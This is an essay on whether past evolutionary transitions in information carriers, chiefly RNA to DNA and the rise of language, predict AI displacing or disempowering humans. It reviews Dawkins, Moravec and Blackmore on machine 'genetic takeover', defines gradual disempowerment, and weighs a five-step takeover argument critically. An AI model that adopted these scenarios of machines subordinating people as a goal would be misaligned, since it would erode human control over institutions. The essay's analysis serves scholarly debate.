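# Do major evolutionary transitions in information carriers predict human disempowerment by AI?

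## What are information carriers and major transitions?

Living things inherit information, and what carries it has changed over the history of life. Biologists generally accept that early life kept its genes in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA; all living cells today keep them in DNA. Much later, humans began to pass on skills, rules and knowledge by talking and teaching, so that much heritable information was held outside the genes. Evolutionary biologists count both changes among the major transitions, an idea John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. A major transition is a change in how life stores and transmits heritable information, or in what counts as a reproducing unit. Some biologists and AI researchers now regard artificial intelligence as the next such change and expect it to displace or subordinate humans. Whether the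 earlier transitions support that expectation depends on what happened in each of them and on what kinds of events are counted as major transitions.

### Heredity, replicators and carriers

*Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (Turney, 2018) starts from a standard definition of heredity, in which individuals resemble their relatives, and especially their parents, more than they resemble unrelated individuals. For example, seeds from a tall pea plant tend to grow into tall pea plants. Evolution by natural selection follows when individuals also vary and some variants leave more offspring than others.

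A replicator is anything that is copied along with its variations, with some variants leaving more copies than others. For example, a bacterium duplicates its genes each time it divides, occasionally making an error that passes into all later copies of the altered gene. If the altered gene protects the cell from an antibiotic, it will soon outnumber the original in a patient who takes that drug. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term to generalise from genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins held that natural selection cannot happen without replicators, while other accounts require only reproduction. The disagreement matters for culture because someone who learns to cook from several relatives may not reproduce anyone's recipe exactly.

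An information carrier is a medium that stores heritable information and passes it on. For example, a cookbook, a baker's memory and a file on a phone can all carry the same bread recipe. RNA, DNA, human minds, writing and computer memory are all information carriers.

Carriers differ in how much variety they can pass on. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, Szathmáry (2015) distinguishes limited heredity, where a system can transmit only a few types, from unlimited heredity, where the possible types vastly outnumber the individuals that will ever exist. A simple self-copying molecule has limited heredity, because almost any change to it stops the copying reaction. DNA has unlimited heredity, since a stretch 100 letters long has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, roughly 10⁶⁰. New inheritance systems tend to start out limited and become unlimited later. Language also has unlimited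 heredity, and Szathmáry credits it with making open-ended, cumulative culture possible.

Biologists give changes in inheritance a special place among evolutionary novelties because they alter what can evolve afterwards, whereas a new wing or tooth changes one lineage's way of life. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* gives the example of chromosomes, which link many genes into one molecule. Natural selection may have favoured this linkage because linked genes replicate at the same time, so they compete less with one another, and because genes that work well together end up in the same offspring. The linkage also allowed organisms to later evolve networks of interacting genes that unlinked replicators could not have evolved.

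### The lists of 1995 and 2015

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wanted to explain why some lineages have become more complex when many have not. Szathmáry concedes that one can still see the Earth as dominated by prokaryotes, the simple cells without a nucleus that include bacteria. Complexity might even rise on average by pure drift, since life started near the minimum and could hardly get simpler. Their 1995 book proposed instead that a small number of transitions explain most of the increase, and it named eight, which *Early evolution without a tree of life* also lists.

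Szathmáry's revision has seven entries. It merges the two earliest transitions, the enclosure of molecules in compartments and the linking of genes into chromosomes, into the origin of protocells (primitive cells). It adds plastids, the photosynthetic structures in plants and algae, which descend from bacteria that a larger cell engulfed. It drops sex because a mating pair, though it had looked like a new kind of unit, does not become part of anything larger or produce further mating pairs. Szathmáry now treats sex as part of the origin of eukaryotic cells, the complex cells of animals, plants and fungi, but allows that a better account of that origin could reverse this decision.

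| 1995 list | 2015 list | New reproducing unit? | Change of carrier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules to molecules in compartments | Protocells | Yes | No |
| Independent replicators to chromosomes | Part of protocells | Yes | No: same medium, now linked |
| RNA as gene and enzyme to DNA as gene, protein as enzyme | Genetic code and translation | Disputed | Yes: DNA takes over storage |
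| Prokaryotes to eukaryotes | Eukaryotic cells | Yes | No |
| Asexual clones to sexual populations | Part of eukaryotic cells | No | No: same medium, new way of mixing it |
| (absent) | Plastids | Yes | No |
| Single cells to multicellular organisms | Multicellularity | Yes | Adds epigenetic inheritance |
| Solitary animals to colonies with sterile castes | Eusocial animal societies | Yes | Adds signalling and social learning |
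| Primate societies to human societies with language | Societies with natural language | Disputed | Yes: adds language and culture |

The last column shows whether the medium itself changed or a new one appeared beside it. Szathmáry uses a broader standard and finds something new in the storage, use or transmission of information at every step. For eukaryotic cells, for instance, he points to a genome spread over several cooperating compartments. That arrangement was new, but the medium was still DNA. In the multicellular row, epigenetic inheritance means the chemical marks and similar cell states that let a dividing liver cell produce more liver cells, although nearly every cell in the body holds the same DNA.

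The third row combines two events. On the theory Turney follows, cells first acquired the genetic code and proteins, which are better catalysts than RNA, and only later began storing their genes in DNA instead of RNA.

### A new carrier is not a new individual

A transition in individuality is a major transition in which units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. For example, the ancestors of mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with energy, were free-living bacteria, but mitochondria now multiply only inside cells. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) distinguish this process from the emergence of a new inheritance system and note that the two often coincide but need not.

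The genetic code and language seem to have changed how information is transmitted without creating a new kind of individual. The genetic code is the set of rules by which a cell translates the letters of a gene into the building blocks of a protein. Before it existed, RNA had to both store information and do the chemical work, and a molecule good at one task was not necessarily good at the other. The code allowed different molecules to do each task. In *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity*, La, Grochau‐Wright and colleagues (2025) accept that the code and language were major changes in the transmission of information, but deny that either created a new individual, because the unit on which selection acts stayed the same.

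Szathmáry disagrees about the genetic code. In his scenario, two lineages of early cells have codes that overlap only in part, and gene exchange brings both sets of rules into one cell. Amino acids from each set are then built into the cell's proteins, including the proteins that operate the other set. After that, neither set can replicate without the other, and the change is practically irreversible. He therefore classes the code as an "egalitarian" transition, meaning a union of unlike partners, such as the one that produced the eukaryotic cell. His argument rests on a reconstruction of events that left no direct trace, and the partners in it are sets of molecules already inside cells. It shows how parts can become locked together, but not how free-living organisms give up their independence, as the ancestors of mitochondria did.

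He is more guarded about language. He grants that human groups are too fluid to form a new individual as cells form a body or termites a mound, and he calls the change a transition in individuality only in a looser sense, citing cooperation among non-relatives, food sharing and a powerful new inheritance system. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, thinks even that goes too far, because a unit of selection has to reproduce, and societies mostly grow or spread and seldom produce daughter societies that compete in their turn. On this view, human history may well contain major transitions but no transitions in individuality. The question remains open. Several papers in the journal issue that Carmel and colleagues introduce argue that humans have gone through a transition in individuality, though its editors deliberately placed a sceptic last.

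Which precedents apply to AI depends on whether the question is about a change in information carrier or a change in individuality. The fate of RNA is evidence about what happens to an old medium when the carrier changes, while mitochondria are evidence about what happens to organisms or molecules that lose the ability to reproduce alone. Although both kinds of change appear on the same list of major transitions, evidence about one does not answer questions about the other.

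### Does the list hold together?

Several biologists think the list of major transitions was a mistake from the start, or at least untidy. La and colleagues call it a mixed collection of events with different causes. They point out that Maynard Smith's first paper on the subject, in 1988, covered only levels of organisation, such as cells and multicellular bodies, and that changes in how information is transmitted were added later. They argue that transitions in individuality do form a natural group, because each involves the same problem (how to keep members of a group from cheating) and similar solutions.

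Much of the field has moved in that direction, as Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) describe in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They compare the 1995 and 2015 lists with a later one by the biologist Matthew Herron, who counts only the emergence of new populations of evolutionary individuals. Herron keeps protocells, chromosomes, eukaryotes, plastids, multicellularity and eusociality, adds mutualisms and colonial animals, and drops the genetic code, sex and language. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* likewise notes that the individuality approach leaves out sex and language, and says that its adherents narrow the list to make the theory more coherent. Mills and colleagues also warn against reading the transitions as steps toward human intelligence, since some of them, such as the evolution of colonies in naked mole-rats,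 did not occur in human ancestry.

Szathmáry replies that the theory's double character is "a feature rather than a bug". Anything that evolves must both multiply and pass on its variations, so a theory of evolution's largest steps ought to cover changes in both multiplication and inheritance. He adds that nobody ever claimed that all the transitions share all the same features. This is a fair defence of the list as a survey of important events, but a weaker defence of its use for forecasting. Szathmáry does not offer it for that purpose, and he holds that a theory can explain a good deal without predicting much.

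Whichever version of the list is used, the comparison with AI cannot draw on eight precedents for a change of information carrier. Most entries on the full list are about something else, and narrowing the list for the sake of unity removes the entries that look most like the arrival of a new carrier. Under the strict test in the table, there are two clear precedents, the move from RNA to DNA and the rise of language, and perhaps two more if epigenetic marks and animal social learning count. DNA took over the storage of the genome from RNA, but the other new carriers worked alongside DNA without replacing it.

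### What can become of an older carrier

An older carrier is retained if it still exists and still has an important function. It is subordinated if it still exists but the newer carrier controls how it is copied or what effects it has. It is eliminated if nothing copies it any longer.

Retention and subordination often go together. A hospital that moves its records from paper to a database may still print wristbands and medicine labels. The hospital has retained paper because it still does a necessary job, but the database now determines what appears on it. Similarly, cells cannot function without RNA, but they make it from DNA templates. Turney writes that the RNA genome was eliminated once it became redundant. This is right about RNA's role as the permanent store of genes in that line of descent, but it would be wrong about RNA in general. Each case therefore requires identifying which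 role of the old carrier has ended.

Koonin (2016), in *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, cautions that the word "transition" does not imply replacement, because simpler and more complex forms of life come to coexist. Bacteria still thrive in soil some two billion years after a few of their relatives became mitochondria. However, the survival of these free-living bacteria reveals little about the conditions under which the absorbed bacteria survived.

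The human outcome at issue is gradual disempowerment, a slow, lasting loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. It can result from many separate decisions to let machines do what people used to do, and it involves no sudden seizure of power.

Gradual disempowerment differs from extinction in that people remain alive, possibly in large numbers and in comfort, but no longer steer the institutions they live under. It is also slower than a sudden takeover and lacks a decisive moment when an AI system, or a group using one, captures control and people could in principle detect and resist it. In terms of carriers, extinction would correspond to elimination, while gradual disempowerment would look more like subordination, whether or not humans still had a role in work that matters.

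## How does the argument from past transitions to human displacement run?

The argument grew out of a theory about the origin of life. The Glasgow chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first genes were made of clay and that nucleic acids (RNA and DNA) later replaced them. Richard Dawkins, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the psychologist Susan Blackmore applied the idea of one replicator taking over from another to human culture and then to computers. They disagree about what replaces what, and some of them offer little more than an analogy.

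### Cairns-Smith: from clay to nucleic acid

Cairns-Smith made his full case in *Genetic Takeover* (1982) and retold it for general readers in *Seven clues to the origin of life* (1985). In the later book, he points out that all known living things are very complicated and share the same central machinery. This makes the origin of life hard to explain, because natural selection can build complicated machinery in small steps only once something is already replicating, and DNA cannot replicate without complicated machinery.

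Cairns-Smith proposed that a simpler replicator came first and has since vanished. Dawkins, in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), explains the idea with Cairns-Smith's image of a stone arch. An arch without mortar collapses unless every stone is in place, so nobody can build one stone by stone without support. But a builder can lay the arch over a heap of stones and then remove the heap.

Cairns-Smith thought the first genes were patterns of flaws in clay crystals. A clay crystal grows in layers, and a flaw in one layer tends to recur in the next. When the crystal breaks, each piece can go on growing with the same flaws, so the pattern could be inherited. Some clays might then have begun to produce organic molecules that helped them grow or hold together. One of these molecules, RNA or something like it, may at first have only coated the clay particles and later become able to copy itself. For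 a time organisms had both kinds of gene. Eventually, in Cairns-Smith's summary, control of their synthesis "passed entirely to the organic genes".

This argument concerns chemistry on the early Earth, and the evidence for it is thin. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry rejected it in their 1995 book, in a passage reproduced in Tim Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*. They accepted that clay crystals multiply, but found no convincing demonstration of heredity in them and no assurance that evolving clay could have become complex enough to produce RNA. Even *The Origin of Life*, a sympathetic website, lists the lack of a clear example of a genetic takeover among the objections. The move from RNA to DNA is a much better candidate for such a takeover than clay, and a better starting point for an argument about AI.

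### Dawkins: new replicators tend to take over

The general claim comes from Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which argues that genes matter in evolution because they are replicators, and that other things could be replicators too. Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, such as a tune, a fashion or a way of making pots. He wrote that whenever a new kind of replicator can copy itself, "the new replicators will tend to take over", and the evolution they start need not be subservient to the old.

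"Take over" can mean destroying the earlier information carrier or only ending its monopoly. Elsewhere in the same book, Dawkins supposes that if DNA had unrelated predecessors, they were "utterly destroyed". Memes cannot destroy genes in that way, because they need the brains that genes build, so culture ends only the genes' monopoly. Dawkins gives the example of celibacy. A gene for celibacy would normally die out, but the habit can spread if unmarried priests have more time to influence their followers. The habit stops some people from passing on their genes, but human genes in general carry on.

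Dawkins argues for the existence of memes by comparing them with genes on how long they last, how fast they multiply and how accurately people copy them. He admits he is "on shaky ground" about accuracy, since people change ideas as they pass them on. In a note to the 1989 edition, he added that he was not sure whether human culture supports Darwinian evolution, and that his purpose had been "to cut the gene down to size". His sentence about new replicators taking over is therefore a conjecture, and he ended the chapter by saying that humans can rebel against both genes and memes because they can foresee consequences.

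*The Blind Watchmaker* extends the conjecture to computers. After describing the clay theory, Dawkins suggests that "a new kind of genetic takeover" may be starting, as information spreads between brains, books and computers. In what he calls science fiction, he imagines a robot scholar of the distant future working out that its kind descends from an extinct, carbon-based form of life. His one reason for taking the idea seriously is that culture evolves many orders of magnitude faster than DNA.

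### Moravec: machines that no longer need people

Moravec based a forecast on the likeness. He presented it in 1987 at the first conference on artificial life, in a talk later published as *Human Culture* (1989), and developed it in *Mind Children* (1988), which begins with Cairns-Smith's theory. He writes that our ancestors depended almost entirely on their genes, whereas we also depend on knowledge held in nervous systems, libraries and computers. This culture still needs living people, but machines do more each year to maintain and extend it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. At that point "the new genetic takeover will be complete" and human DNA will be "out of a job". Moravec expected machines as complex as humans within a century.

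In this version, culture survives, and machines replace the human body and the genes that build it. The forecast depends on the claim that machines will come to match every essential human function. Cairns-Smith's theory gives the forecast a name and a pattern but no evidence about robots. Even if the claim is true, it shows only that culture could continue without people. For the human race to be "swept away", as Moravec puts it, machines would also have to compete with people and win. Moravec does not regard this future as a tragedy, and some later writers think succession by machines would be good, but whether it would be good is a separate question from whether it will happen.

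According to a post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, AI could exist on its own only if robots repaired its hardware, recycled the materials, mined replacements and adapted the whole system as the environment changed. For now, in the post's account, AI cannot exist without humans and can take over only with their help.

### Blackmore: a third replicator

Blackmore (2010) argues in *Temes* that a third replicator is emerging after genes and memes, in the form of digital information that machines copy, vary and select. She called its units "temes" and later renamed them "tremes". In her account, each new replicator builds on what the previous one produced. Genes built animals, and one of them began to imitate, which started the evolution of memes. Imitation eventually produced computers, which are now starting to copy information in a new way.

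Blackmore's test for a new replicator is whether machines copy, vary and select information without humans. In 2010 computers already copied information very accurately. She conceded that humans still did most of the varying and selecting, but some programs were recombining old texts into new ones, and search engines were choosing which pages people saw. In a later talk, reported in the Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes*, she held that machines now do all three without humans. The report's example is software at Amazon and Google that varies and selects advertisements. This is weak evidence of independence if the software keeps the advertisements that people click on, because human preferences then still determine much of the selection.

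She describes people as "stepping stones from one replicator to the next", still necessary to run the power stations but less and less significant. She does not predict that they will disappear, and suggested in reply to a reader that they might end up as little more than energy providers, like mitochondria. Her forecast is closer to gradual disempowerment than Dawkins's or Moravec's is. It is also the least supported part of her case, since it relies mainly on analogies with mitochondria and with the way humans spread over the planet. She does give one reason to doubt that people could prevent this outcome. She argues that people can affect a vast evolutionary process from inside it, as they do through genetic engineering, but cannot control it, whereas Dawkins's hope of rebellion assumes that they can.

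Blackmore stated her case in its strongest form to provoke debate, and she lists the main objections to memes. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, deny that cultural variants are replicators. Other critics say that memes have no clear boundaries, or that people reconstruct ideas instead of copying them. Blackmore replies that some memes are discrete and form lineages. The objection about copying applies less to digital files, which computers copy almost perfectly.

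### How much information, and how much control?

*Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) estimated that the world stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes digitally in 2014. One byte can encode four letters of DNA, so one copy of the genome of each of the 7.2 billion people then alive would fill about 10¹⁹ bytes, roughly a 500th of the digital total.

All the DNA in all the cells on Earth amounts to about 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs, or 1.325 × 10³⁷ bytes, roughly 2.65 × 10¹⁵ times the digital total. If digital storage grows by a fraction *g* each year, it will equal the DNA total after ln(2.65 × 10¹⁵) / ln(1 + *g*) years. Gillings and colleagues give a growth rate of 30 to 38 per cent and about 110 years to reach that point. That figure corresponds to growth of 38 per cent, and at 30 per cent it would take about 135 years.

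The size of the gap also depends on whether one measures information stored or information transmitted. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) estimates that living things together transmit about 10²⁴ bits per second, perhaps a billion times the rate for technology.

None of these quantities measures control. A small amount of information can control how another carrier is copied or what it does, while a large amount may not. The largest known plant genome has about forty times as many base pairs as the human genome, by the figures in *Information in the Biosphere*, but this gives the plant no control over people. In *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, the computer scientist Leonard Adleman (2024) gives the length of the smallpox genome as about 185,000 letters, which would fit in a file of about 46 kilobytes, and estimates that the virus killed about a billion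 people. Totals also include repeated copies of the same information, such as one genome in every cell of a body or one video on a million phones.

Gillings and colleagues give better evidence of control elsewhere in their paper, noting that automated programs carry out most stock-market transactions and that AI runs electricity grids. To establish control, one would still need to know who sets the programs' goals and who can switch them off. They argue that a major transition is already under way but leave its outcome open. Biological and digital information might compete, or they might merge into a larger whole with a division of labour. Gillings added, in Macquarie University's *Man vs Wi-Fi*, that any symbiosis can turn parasitic.

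### The argument in five steps

A strong version of the argument can leave out the weakest parts of these accounts. Its precedent can be RNA and DNA instead of clay. It does not require machines to be conscious, which both Blackmore and Gillings et al. consider irrelevant. Its claim is only that newer carriers come to govern older ones, so it is not refuted by every cell still using RNA.

1. The medium that carries heritable information has changed before.
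2. In those changes, the newer carrier came to govern the older one.
3. AI is a new information carrier.
4. Humans stand to AI as the older carriers stood to the newer ones.
5. Therefore, AI will probably subordinate or eliminate humans.

The first premise requires historical cases in which a different medium took on a hereditary role. A new kind of organism or colony does not count, even if its appearance is listed as a major transition.

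Supporting the second claim requires evidence that the newer carrier gained control of the older one in each case. Greater speed or volume is not enough. For genes and culture, the evidence would have to show that learned habits have more influence on which genes spread than genes have on which habits spread. It would also have to include any new carriers that never gained control, because a list of only successful takeovers would make takeover look inevitable.

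The third premise requires AI systems to pass on information with variations that affect how widely the systems are copied. Storing human culture is not enough, since libraries do that too. AI may be one more medium for human culture if people choose which systems to copy, but it looks more like a carrier with its own evolution if systems spread because they are good at spreading. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's 2026 warning about evolvable AI concerns this premise. Evolvable AI is AI whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

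"Humans" in the fourth premise could mean human genes, human minds as carriers of culture, or people with their interests and institutions. Moravec writes mostly about genes and bodies, Blackmore about people's role in copying. On any of these readings, the argument requires that whatever decided the older carrier's fate also applies to humans. Suppose DNA displaced RNA because it is copied more accurately. Gillings and colleagues give error rates of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ for copying RNA and 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ for DNA. Computers likewise copy a story more accurately than a person retells it, but the premise would need evidence that such accuracy gives AI control over people.

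How well past transitions support the "probably" in the conclusion depends on how many there are and how closely they resemble the present case. Elimination and subordination also need different evidence. Elimination requires machines that can sustain themselves without human labour, and a reason why people would then die out. Subordination could come much earlier, while people were still running the power stations. The evidence for it would be that people could no longer change the decisions that governed their lives.

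## What happened to RNA when DNA took over storage?

The move from RNA to DNA is the best-supported case of a genetic takeover, but it happened billions of years ago and left no fossils. The evidence for it comes from the chemistry of living cells, comparisons of genes, and computer simulations of how the change could have happened.

### How firm is the RNA world?

According to the RNA world hypothesis, early life used RNA both to store genes and to speed up chemical reactions, a job that proteins mostly do today. RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, each carrying a chemical group called a base. The bases pair up in a fixed way, so a chain can act as a template by lining up the matching units of a new chain. A chain that folds into a shape that speeds up a reaction is called a ribozyme. RNA could have replicated without the proteins that DNA needs, so the hypothesis offers another answer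 to the problem that led Cairns-Smith to his clay hypothesis.

The hypothesis combines two claims, and the evidence for them differs. One is that RNA stored genes before DNA did. Cells still make DNA's building blocks by modifying RNA's, and *The two ages of the RNA world* (Forterre, 2005) describes a consensus that RNA genomes came first. RNA may itself have replaced a simpler carrier, but the evidence for any particular predecessor is much weaker.

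The bolder claim is that life at first had no proteins built from genetic instructions. That would require an RNA that can copy RNA. Biologists have not found one in any living thing, and for decades they could not make a compact, efficient one. Koonin (2026) reports in *The first major transition* that researchers have now evolved one in the laboratory that is only 45 units long, and that another RNA, 64 units long, can link amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. He thinks such findings make the RNA world increasingly realistic, though he expects that the first RNA replicators arose inside primitive compartments that already had a simple metabolism.

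Kathryn Lanier and Loren Williams reject the whole approach in *The Origin of Life: Models and Data* (2017). They argue that a ribozyme evolved with the help of modern proteins reveals little about the early Earth, and that Darwinian evolution seems unable to replace life's basic molecules at all. Their example is guanine, one of the four bases, which became much easier to damage when oxygen built up some two billion years ago. Guanine in a mammalian cell is now damaged about 100,000 times a day. No lineage has replaced it, because too many other processes depend on it, and cells evolved elaborate repair systems instead.

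This is good evidence that a mature cell cannot easily change its basic chemistry. It is weaker evidence about early cells, where fewer processes depended on any one molecule. The switch from RNA to DNA was also a relatively small change, because DNA is a modified RNA that follows the same pairing rules, so each can serve as a template for the other. A switch from clay to RNA would have lacked these shared pairing rules.

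### How genes could pass from RNA to DNA

DNA differs from RNA in two small ways. Its sugar lacks one oxygen atom, and it uses the base thymine where RNA uses uracil. Thymine is uracil with a methyl group (one carbon atom and three hydrogens) attached. From the enzymes that cells and viruses still use, *Origin and Evolution of DNA and DNA Replication Machineries* and Forterre reconstruct a likely route:

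1. An enzyme called ribonucleotide reductase removes the oxygen atom from the building blocks of RNA. Chemists call this reaction a reduction. The products still include uracil, so the first DNA probably contained uracil too, as the genomes of a few viruses do today.
2. A reverse transcriptase lines up the new building blocks along an RNA template and so copies a gene from RNA into DNA.
3. A polymerase, an enzyme that builds chains on a template, copies the gene back from DNA into RNA. The cell still gets the RNA it needs for its daily work.
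4. A DNA polymerase copies DNA directly from DNA. Genes can now pass down the generations without returning to RNA.
5. Another enzyme attaches methyl groups to uracil, which turns it into thymine.

The enzymes in steps 2 to 4 could have evolved from existing enzymes. Reverse transcriptases, several DNA polymerases and many RNA polymerases have similar structures, which suggests that they descend from an enzyme that copied RNA. DNA polymerases also cannot start a new strand by themselves. They usually extend a short piece of RNA, which the cell later removes. Many biologists regard this dependence on RNA as a relic of the time when RNA stored genetic information.

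The last step made repair easier. Cytosine, another base, sometimes decays into uracil. A repair enzyme could not tell the decayed base from a normal uracil in RNA, but in DNA with thymine, any uracil is a mistake, and enzymes cut it out. Two unrelated families of enzymes make thymine, so this step must have evolved at least twice, probably under strong selection.

Researchers disagree about whether proteins came before DNA. Step 1 produces free radicals, highly reactive molecules that would probably break an RNA enzyme (a ribozyme) apart, so Forterre holds that proteins must have catalyzed this step from the start. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *The emergence of DNA in the RNA world*, think DNA could have come first, because the machinery for making proteins is far more complicated than a single ribozyme. They concede that nobody has demonstrated a ribozyme that carries out the reduction.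 Simulations of the takeover usually leave proteins out, so they may describe a simpler cell than the one in which DNA took over.

### How copying errors limit a genome

DNA made longer genomes possible. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed that inaccurate copying limits the length of the genome a population can maintain. *Origins of life: the possible and the actual* counts this result, known as the error threshold, among the classics of the field.

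The reasoning is short. Let *u* be the chance of an error at each base. A genome of *L* bases then comes through copying without any error with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*, or approximately e^(−*uL*). Let σ be the selective advantage of the best sequence, meaning that it produces σ times as many copies as its mutants do. The best sequence persists only if its error-free copies keep up with the mutants, which requires σe^(−*uL*) to be greater than 1. The longest genome that selection can maintain is therefore

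*L*max ≈ ln σ / *u*

If σ = 10, ln σ is about 2.3. Ma and colleagues assume a mispairing rate of 0.01 for RNA copied from RNA and 0.001 for DNA copied from DNA. At those rates, the limit is about 230 bases for RNA and 2,300 for DNA. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the limit ten times longer, whereas raising the advantage, σ, from 10 to 100 only doubles it.

Copying with protein enzymes is much more accurate than copying without them. The error rates that Gillings and colleagues give would put the limit on genome length between 23,000 and 2.3 million bases for RNA, and between 230 million and 23 billion for DNA.

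These figures show why DNA allowed genomes to grow, but they do not set a firm limit on the genome size of ancient RNA cells. Forterre argues that biologists have underestimated how accurately RNA can be copied. Some enzymes repair damaged RNA, and researchers have bred an RNA virus that copies its genome with high fidelity. Today's RNA viruses may have small genomes because of their long history as parasites, which can benefit from a high error rate. *The Case for an Early Biological Origin of DNA* adds that modern RNA polymerases can proofread, so early cells may have had large RNA genomes.

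### Why DNA would have spread at first

Natural selection could have favoured DNA at the start only if it brought some immediate benefit. The first organism with a little DNA had the same short genome as its neighbours, and it lacked the repair enzymes that later made DNA so reliable. Forterre compares the usual explanation, which relies on these later advantages, to saying that dinosaurs evolved feathers in preparation for the flight of birds.

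Takeuchi, Hogeweg and Koonin (2011), in *On the Origin of DNA Genomes*, looked for such a benefit by simulating two kinds of molecule. Their "RNA" could serve as a template and copy other molecules, while their "DNA" could serve only as a template. The two competed for the same building blocks and were otherwise identical, so DNA had no built-in advantage in stability or accuracy.

Copying took time in this simulation, and an RNA molecule busy copying another could not itself be copied. A good copier therefore left fewer copies of itself than an idle molecule. This favored parasites, molecules that never copied others but readily attached to those that did. In a well-mixed population, such parasites can multiply until the copiers die out, followed by the rest of the population.

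If DNA holds the genes, RNA copiers no longer need to spend time as templates. They can copy continuously, because new copiers are made from the DNA.

Takeuchi and colleagues first simulated the molecules spreading over a surface, using a grid of about a million squares. With RNA alone, the copiers advanced in waves into empty areas, and parasites followed behind and wiped them out. When they allowed mutations that produced DNA-making enzymes, a DNA-based system evolved in which one enzyme copied DNA and another made RNA from it. RNA parasites could not exploit the copying of DNA, so clumps of this system survived when a wave reached them.

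The DNA-based system did not replace the older RNA system, however. It grew more slowly because it needed four kinds of molecule instead of one, and the self-copying RNA filled the gaps it left. The two systems and the parasites coexisted stably. When Takeuchi and colleagues removed all the self-copying RNA, the DNA-based system evolved it again. When they removed the parasites and switched off mutation, the enzyme that made RNA from DNA died out, because DNA's resistance to parasites no longer offset its slower growth.

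They also ran a version in which the molecules lived inside compartments that grew and divided like simple cells. Compartments with DNA displaced the others, though some repeatedly lost the DNA-copying enzyme by chance and became RNA-only. These multiplied faster at first, but selection within them favoured molecules that copied less and less, and eventually the compartments died out. At a tenth of the mutation rate, this decay was too slow to matter, and the RNA-only compartments won.

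A control run supports this explanation. When copying took no time, so that copying others put an RNA at little disadvantage, DNA did not evolve under the original conditions.

The main objection is that DNA's advantage in the simulation depends on the assumption that DNA is inert. Boza, Szilágyi and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of the Division of Labor between Genes and Enzymes*, point out that DNA can also evolve into an enzyme. They also show that the division of labour could have begun within RNA. Copying an RNA strand produces a complementary strand, which can fold differently. In their simulated cells, one strand came to act mainly as an enzyme and the other as the gene. In extreme cases only 4 to 8 per cent of the molecules were gene strands, two or three in each cell. The separation could never be complete, because each strand still had to be copied from the other. DNA may therefore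 have completed a specialisation that was already under way.

### Was DNA a weapon of viruses?

Forterre proposes that DNA's immediate benefit was instead to protect viruses from their hosts' defenses. In this account, cells with RNA genomes fought RNA viruses with enzymes that cut up foreign RNA. A virus that replaced the sugar in its genome with DNA's version would have been immune to these enzymes. Later, some viruses replaced uracil with thymine and so escaped enzymes that had evolved to attack DNA containing uracil.

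Cells could then have acquired DNA from a virus that settled inside them. If a reverse transcriptase was also present, it would gradually have copied useful genes from the cell's RNA into the viral DNA. The virus might have grown too large for its protein shell and lost the ability to leave. Since the viral DNA replicated more efficiently than the cell's RNA genome, it could eventually have come to carry every gene the cell needed, and the RNA genome would have disappeared. The cell's lineage would have continued, but with a genome that began as the DNA of a parasitic virus.

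Modern viruses provide some support. They use single- and double-stranded RNA and DNA, whereas all known cells use double-stranded DNA. Some viruses chemically modify their DNA to protect it from host enzymes. Many also carry their own genes for making DNA's building blocks, and these genes are often only distantly related to the host's. But viral genes evolve quickly, which can make them look older than they are. *Origin and Evolution of DNA and DNA Replication Machineries* presents the idea favorably but notes that it is hard to tell whether the genes first moved from viruses to cells or from cells to viruses.

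The takeover may also have happened more than once. The main DNA-copying enzymes of bacteria are unrelated to those of archaea (another group of simple cells) and eukaryotes. *The ancient Virus World and evolution of cells* describes Forterre's scheme, in which DNA passed from viruses to cells three separate times, once in the ancestors of each group. *Natural History of DNA-Dependent DNA Polymerases* infers at least two origins of DNA genomes in bacteria and one in archaea. Cells may instead have switched to DNA only once, with some lineages later replacing their copying enzymes.

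### When the switch is too fast

Ma and colleagues simulated the takeover in more chemical detail, following individual building blocks inside cells that could grow, divide, merge and burst. Each cell began with an RNA chromosome of five genes. Four encoded ribozymes that copied RNA, made its building blocks in two stages, and made the cell's membrane. The fifth encoded a reductase, the enzyme in step 1 of the chemical route. They gave DNA three advantages over RNA: it broke a hundred times less often, was twice as available as a template, and had a tenth of the copying errors.

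They started with the reductase inactive, then switched it on at different strengths after 700,000 time steps. Strength is the chance that the enzyme converts an RNA building block in a given time step.

| Reductase activity | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | DNA rose, RNA fell, and the whole system collapsed |
| 0.02 | RNA and DNA chromosomes coexisted for almost two million steps, then cells without the reductase began to take over |
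| 0.001 | Almost no effect |

At 0.5, the reductase turned so many building blocks into DNA that too few remained to make ribozymes. The cells had a better store for their genes but lost the ribozymes that catalyzed their reactions and copied their DNA.

This collapse happened only when every cell received the fast enzyme at once. When Ma and colleagues switched the enzyme on after many cells had already lost its gene through mutation, the cells that still had the gene died out and the rest survived. In nature, a new gene begins in one cell, so if the switch to DNA had been too fast, the cells making it would have died out and left the RNA-based population in place.

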